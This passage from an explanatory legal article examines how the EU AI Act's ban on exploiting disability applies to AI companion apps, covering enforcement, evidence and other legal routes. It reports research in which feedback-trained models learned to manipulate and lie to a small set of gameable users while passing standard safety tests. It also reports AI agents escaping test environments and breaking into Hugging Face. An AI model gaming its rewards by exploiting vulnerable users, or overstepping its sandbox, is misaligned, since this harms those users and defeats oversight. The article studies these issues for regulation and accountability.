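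Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not reveal that the gameable users were gullible. Williams and colleagues found that training on user feedback also increased harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Models learn to target gameable users because exploiting them earns good ratings that the models would miss by treating everyone well. Training a companion app to maximise purchases or time spent would create a similar incentive.

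The experiment suggests that version B is possible, but it does not show that real companion apps exploit disabled people. The users were simulated, their vulnerability was not a disability, and the reward was a good rating, not money. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the lack of real users and explain that repeatedly deploying such a model to collect feedback from real people would be costly and might be unethical.

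*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) examines how participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India respond to manipulation by language models in public policy, finance and health. It distinguishes a model's propensity to use manipulative tactics from the effect of those tactics on what people believe and do. Authorities applying point (b) need a similar distinction, because a companion app may use tactics aimed at exploiting a disability without materially distorting anyone's behaviour.

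*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects on behaviour. Some effects lasted at least a week, and people exposed repeatedly were less likely to recover. This makes it more plausible that months of emotional threats could have a lasting effect on the woman in the example. But the study also found that susceptibility depended on wording and context and was not necessarily a fixed trait. A company could therefore argue that its app would have worked on anyone, in which case the manipulation ban would fit the case better.

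The experiments are also relevant to what a provider should foresee. The European Commission warned in February 2025 that training on human feedback can teach a system manipulative techniques. A company that trains a companion app on engagement data would therefore struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen version B.

Sufficient safeguards are harder to identify. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in a booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started discouraging users from booking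 at all.

However, other language models could recognise the openly harmful replies in the therapy setting when they checked conversations like those used in training. The provider would have those conversations, but an outside tester normally would not. Good scores on standard tests should therefore carry little weight if the provider never checked how its system treated its most susceptible users.

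## How the ban is enforced and why that is hard

Article 85 of the AI Act lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national body that investigates and penalises breaches (current version reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*). The woman who spent €4,000 on a companion app may never realise that it exploited her, but if her sister suspects it did, she can file the complaint herself. So could a support worker or a disability organisation.

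### From complaint to fine

The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the sister to an investigation or a decision. Complainants have stronger rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets them go to court if the data protection authority does not tell them within three months how their case is going. Under Recital 170 of the AI Act, the right to complain is in addition to such remedies.

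If the authority takes up the case, it can monitor the app remotely, obtain documentation, data sets and source code, order changes and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. But the Act expressly grants access to data sets and source code only for high-risk systems, and many companion systems are not high-risk. For these, the authority has to rely mainly on the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which lets it demand technical information, inspect business premises unannounced and acquire samples under a cover identity. For example, an official could pose as a customer and open an account on the app.

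An authority that finds a breach orders the company to correct or withdraw the app, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the app from its national market. The Commission and the other member states then have 30 days to object, instead of the usual three months. If none of them objects, authorities throughout the EU must restrict the app too.

A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and none of the money goes to the person harmed. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €700,000. The 2026 amendment gives slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, the same lower cap for lesser breaches but not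 for breaches of Article 5. Authorities must also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, so intent can raise the fine even though the ban does not require it.

### When the AI Office is in charge

The sister may have complained to the wrong body. Under the 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises the providers of certain AI systems. These are systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If a start-up built the companion app on another company's model, a national authority remains in charge.

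National authorities remain responsible for an AI system related to a regulated product, such as a medical device, even if one company developed both the model and the system, unless the system is part of a very large platform. The AI Office also has no authority over deployers unless they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. If a clinic used ChatGPT to exploit its patients, the AI Office would deal with OpenAI and a national authority would deal with the clinic.

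The AI Office accepts complaints from the public through an online tool (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A national authority that suspects a breach can also ask the office to investigate, and the office must reply within four months. It can then inspect premises, appoint outside experts, and order a company to explain its system and keep data that might serve as evidence. A company that defies a binding order risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

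The AI Office can also close a case without finding a breach if the company offers commitments that the office considers sufficient and makes binding. Users might get a safer product sooner this way, but if the first cases under point (b) all ended like this, it would remain unclear what "exploits" means in practice.

The procedural rules for these cases are incomplete. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, covers proceedings about general-purpose AI models. Cases under point (b) would fall under a separate regulation on AI systems, which was still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute broadly supports the draft but wants better protection for third parties who give the Commission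 information, which could matter to a disability organisation or a former employee with evidence against a large company. The missing regulation does not seem to prevent the AI Office from opening a case, because the office's powers come from the amended Act itself.

### The record so far

Article 5 formally became enforceable in August 2025, but the Act's chapter on market surveillance, which includes the right to complain, has applied only since 2 August 2026. This is why Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the bans was only about to begin.

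Member states had to appoint their authorities by August 2025, and most were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union acknowledged the delay in setting up national governance. By 17 June, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine states had appointed both authorities that the Act requires, 12 had done so in part and six had appointed none. This count is somewhat too strict for point (b) because it includes the notifying authority, which deals with the bodies that certify high-risk systems and plays no part in enforcing the bans.

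The situation looks better in a later survey, Cabas Arráiz's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (2026), which mapped 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It classed the arrangements as pending or undefined in only two of the 30 countries, Bulgaria and Iceland. Yet a few weeks earlier, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) had reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. There is no reliable count for December, and the surveys record which bodies governments have named, not whether those bodies have the staff and expertise to investigate a chatbot.

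A search up to 5 December 2026 found no investigation, decision or fine based on point (b). National authorities may be examining complaints that they have not made public. The AI Office must publish any decision that finds a breach or accepts commitments, so a completed case there would be public.

The AI Office has been busy with other parts of the Act. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the first formal cases could open in December, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and reached outside organisations. Those cases would concern the rules for models, which carry a maximum fine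 of €15 million or 3% of turnover. The unit that evaluates such models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Four months without a case under point (b) is too short a time to call the ban a failure, but the AI Office seems unlikely to prioritise a case about a companion app over cases about escaped agents.

### Problems of proof

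A companion system's threats are harder for inspectors to find than a misleading billboard because they appear only in private conversations, and another user of the same app may never receive one. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, has complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benifei was talking about security, but authorities similarly depend on companies when the evidence is a chat log.

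Authorities have some ways around this problem. The woman can use the GDPR to demand a copy of her personal data, which should include her conversations, and give it to the authority. Employees can report a provider through the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool. Officials posing as customers are less likely to succeed, because an app that has adapted to one person over six months may treat a new account differently. If the app behaves harmfully towards only a few users, as the model did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a handful of test accounts could easily miss the problem. The provider's records are therefore the best evidence, and the authority needs to secure them before the company deletes them.

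The next difficulty is linking the app's behaviour to disability. The provider may not record which users are disabled, and the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing health data without explicit consent or another specific justification. A company could say that it did not know which users were disabled and could not lawfully have found out.

This defence is weaker than it sounds. A system can respond to signs of a disability that nobody has labelled, as version B of the app illustrates. The woman or her family can also give the authority evidence of her intellectual disability, so it does not need this from the provider. To show a wider pattern, the authority could compare chat logs shared by disabled volunteers with those of other users. Ruling out ordinary loneliness as the explanation would be harder, because chat logs can show when the threats came, but experts may disagree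 about why they worked on her.

The amendment has also weakened the claim that a provider could not lawfully check whether its system harms disabled users. A new Article 4a allows providers of any AI system to process sensitive data, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider might use this to find out whether its app threatens disabled users more often than others. But the article does not require providers to check, and it is debatable whether exploitation counts as "bias". The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, which could leave investigators with less evidence.

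Even with the logs, the authority has to connect the exploitation to the woman's behaviour and her behaviour to the harm. She might have spent the money anyway. The company's own experiments could settle this, because app developers routinely show different users different versions of a feature and measure which earns more. If users who received the threats spent three times as much as those who did not, the company would find it hard to argue that the threats had no effect. If the company never ran such a test, the authority would have to compare spending before and after the threats began, which is less convincing. Likely harm is enough, but the authority still needs evidence that harm is likely, and press reports will seldom provide it.

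Providers can also point to their safeguards or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Complaints help to rebut the second argument, even when an authority does not act on them immediately. Once the sister has written to the company, it can no longer say that it had no warning, and after ten similar letters it would struggle to call the next user's loss unforeseeable. An authority should therefore ask for the company's customer service records as well as its safety policies.

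All this assumes that somebody complains. A person with an intellectual disability may not recognise the exploitation, may feel attached to the companion, or may be unable to complete a form that requires them to name the provision the company has breached. EU law requires public bodies in the member states to make their websites accessible, which helps a blind user with a screen reader but does not guarantee a form in plain language or a person to help fill it in. Third parties can also complain, but that does little for someone who lives alone and confides mainly in the app. Authorities could reach more of these people by working with disability organisations and accepting complaints by telephone or in person.

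### Objections to the 2026 amendment

Disability organisations' objections to the amendment go beyond point (b). The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* objects to the wider use of sensitive data under Article 4a, the delay to the rules for high-risk systems, the weaker duty to train staff in AI and the reduced detail companies must register when they claim an exemption from the high-risk rules. The forum welcomes the new bans on sexual imagery but thinks they deserved their own legislative process.

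The European Disability Forum's objection about equality bodies, the public bodies that combat discrimination, is the most relevant to enforcement. Under the original Act, these bodies could request documents on high-risk systems directly from providers and deployers. Now they have to go through the market surveillance authority, which the Forum fears will make discrimination harder to investigate. The concern is reasonable, especially where the authority is new or understaffed, although the amendment requires the authority to grant access without undue delay and to obtain documents from the company if necessary.

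However, equality bodies have not lost access to information about most companion systems, because the old right covered only high-risk systems. The new wording drops that limit, so an equality body might now obtain, through the authority, information about a companion app that it could not have requested before. It may not find much, since the Act requires little documentation for systems that are not high-risk.

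The forum's objection to Article 4a is harder to resolve. Disabled people have good reason not to want more companies handling data about their health. But a provider that never checks how its system treats disabled users is less likely to discover that it exploits them. Strict supervision of the safeguards, largely by data protection authorities, would meet part of the objection.

### Other legal routes

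The AI Act is often not the easiest law to use. Several others require less proof, though each covers only part of the problem.

| Legal route | What must be proved | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act | Exploitation of a disability, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | No compensation |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | An unfair practice likely to distort a consumer's economic decisions | Commercial practices only |
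| Digital Services Act: manipulative design | A design that deceives, manipulates or seriously impairs free choice | Online platforms only |
| Digital Services Act: advertising | Advertising based on profiling with sensitive data | Advertising on online platforms only |
| GDPR | Unlawful processing of personal data | Does not ban manipulation as such |
| Product liability | A defect, damage and a causal link | No compensation for purely financial loss |

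In the €4,000 case, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive looks like the best option. It protects consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity", age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The test is how the practice affects an average member of that group. There is no threshold for harm, so the directive could cover a loss of just €40. Consumers harmed by an unfair practice are entitled to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract. But the directive protects economic decisions, so it would be of little use if the companion had persuaded the woman to stop seeing her friends, without any connection to a purchase.

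The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces to manipulate users, but this rule does not apply where the consumer directive or the GDPR already covers the practice. A private chat between one user and an AI companion is also probably not an "online platform", because a platform by definition distributes users' content to the public. The same law prohibits platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, including health data. A social network that sold advertisers access to users with depression could breach that rule even if nobody bought anything.

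The GDPR can apply to companion apps more directly. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million, in part because it lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had changed anybody's behaviour. The Court of Justice has held that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal protected information only indirectly. An app that infers an intellectual disability from the way someone writes may therefore need a special justification. That would make version B of the companion app risky under the GDPR whether or not point (b) applied.

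The woman could also sue. The AI Act does not give her a right to compensation, but in some countries she could argue that the company broke a law meant to protect people like her. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. The EU's new product liability rules cover software that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. They allow courts to order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, to presume a defect or a causal link. They cover medically recognised psychological injury, so they might help someone who had a breakdown because of a chatbot, but not someone who had only lost savings. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

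The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the Council would have to adopt the act before it could bind any company, so a case like the woman's will depend on existing laws for the next few years.
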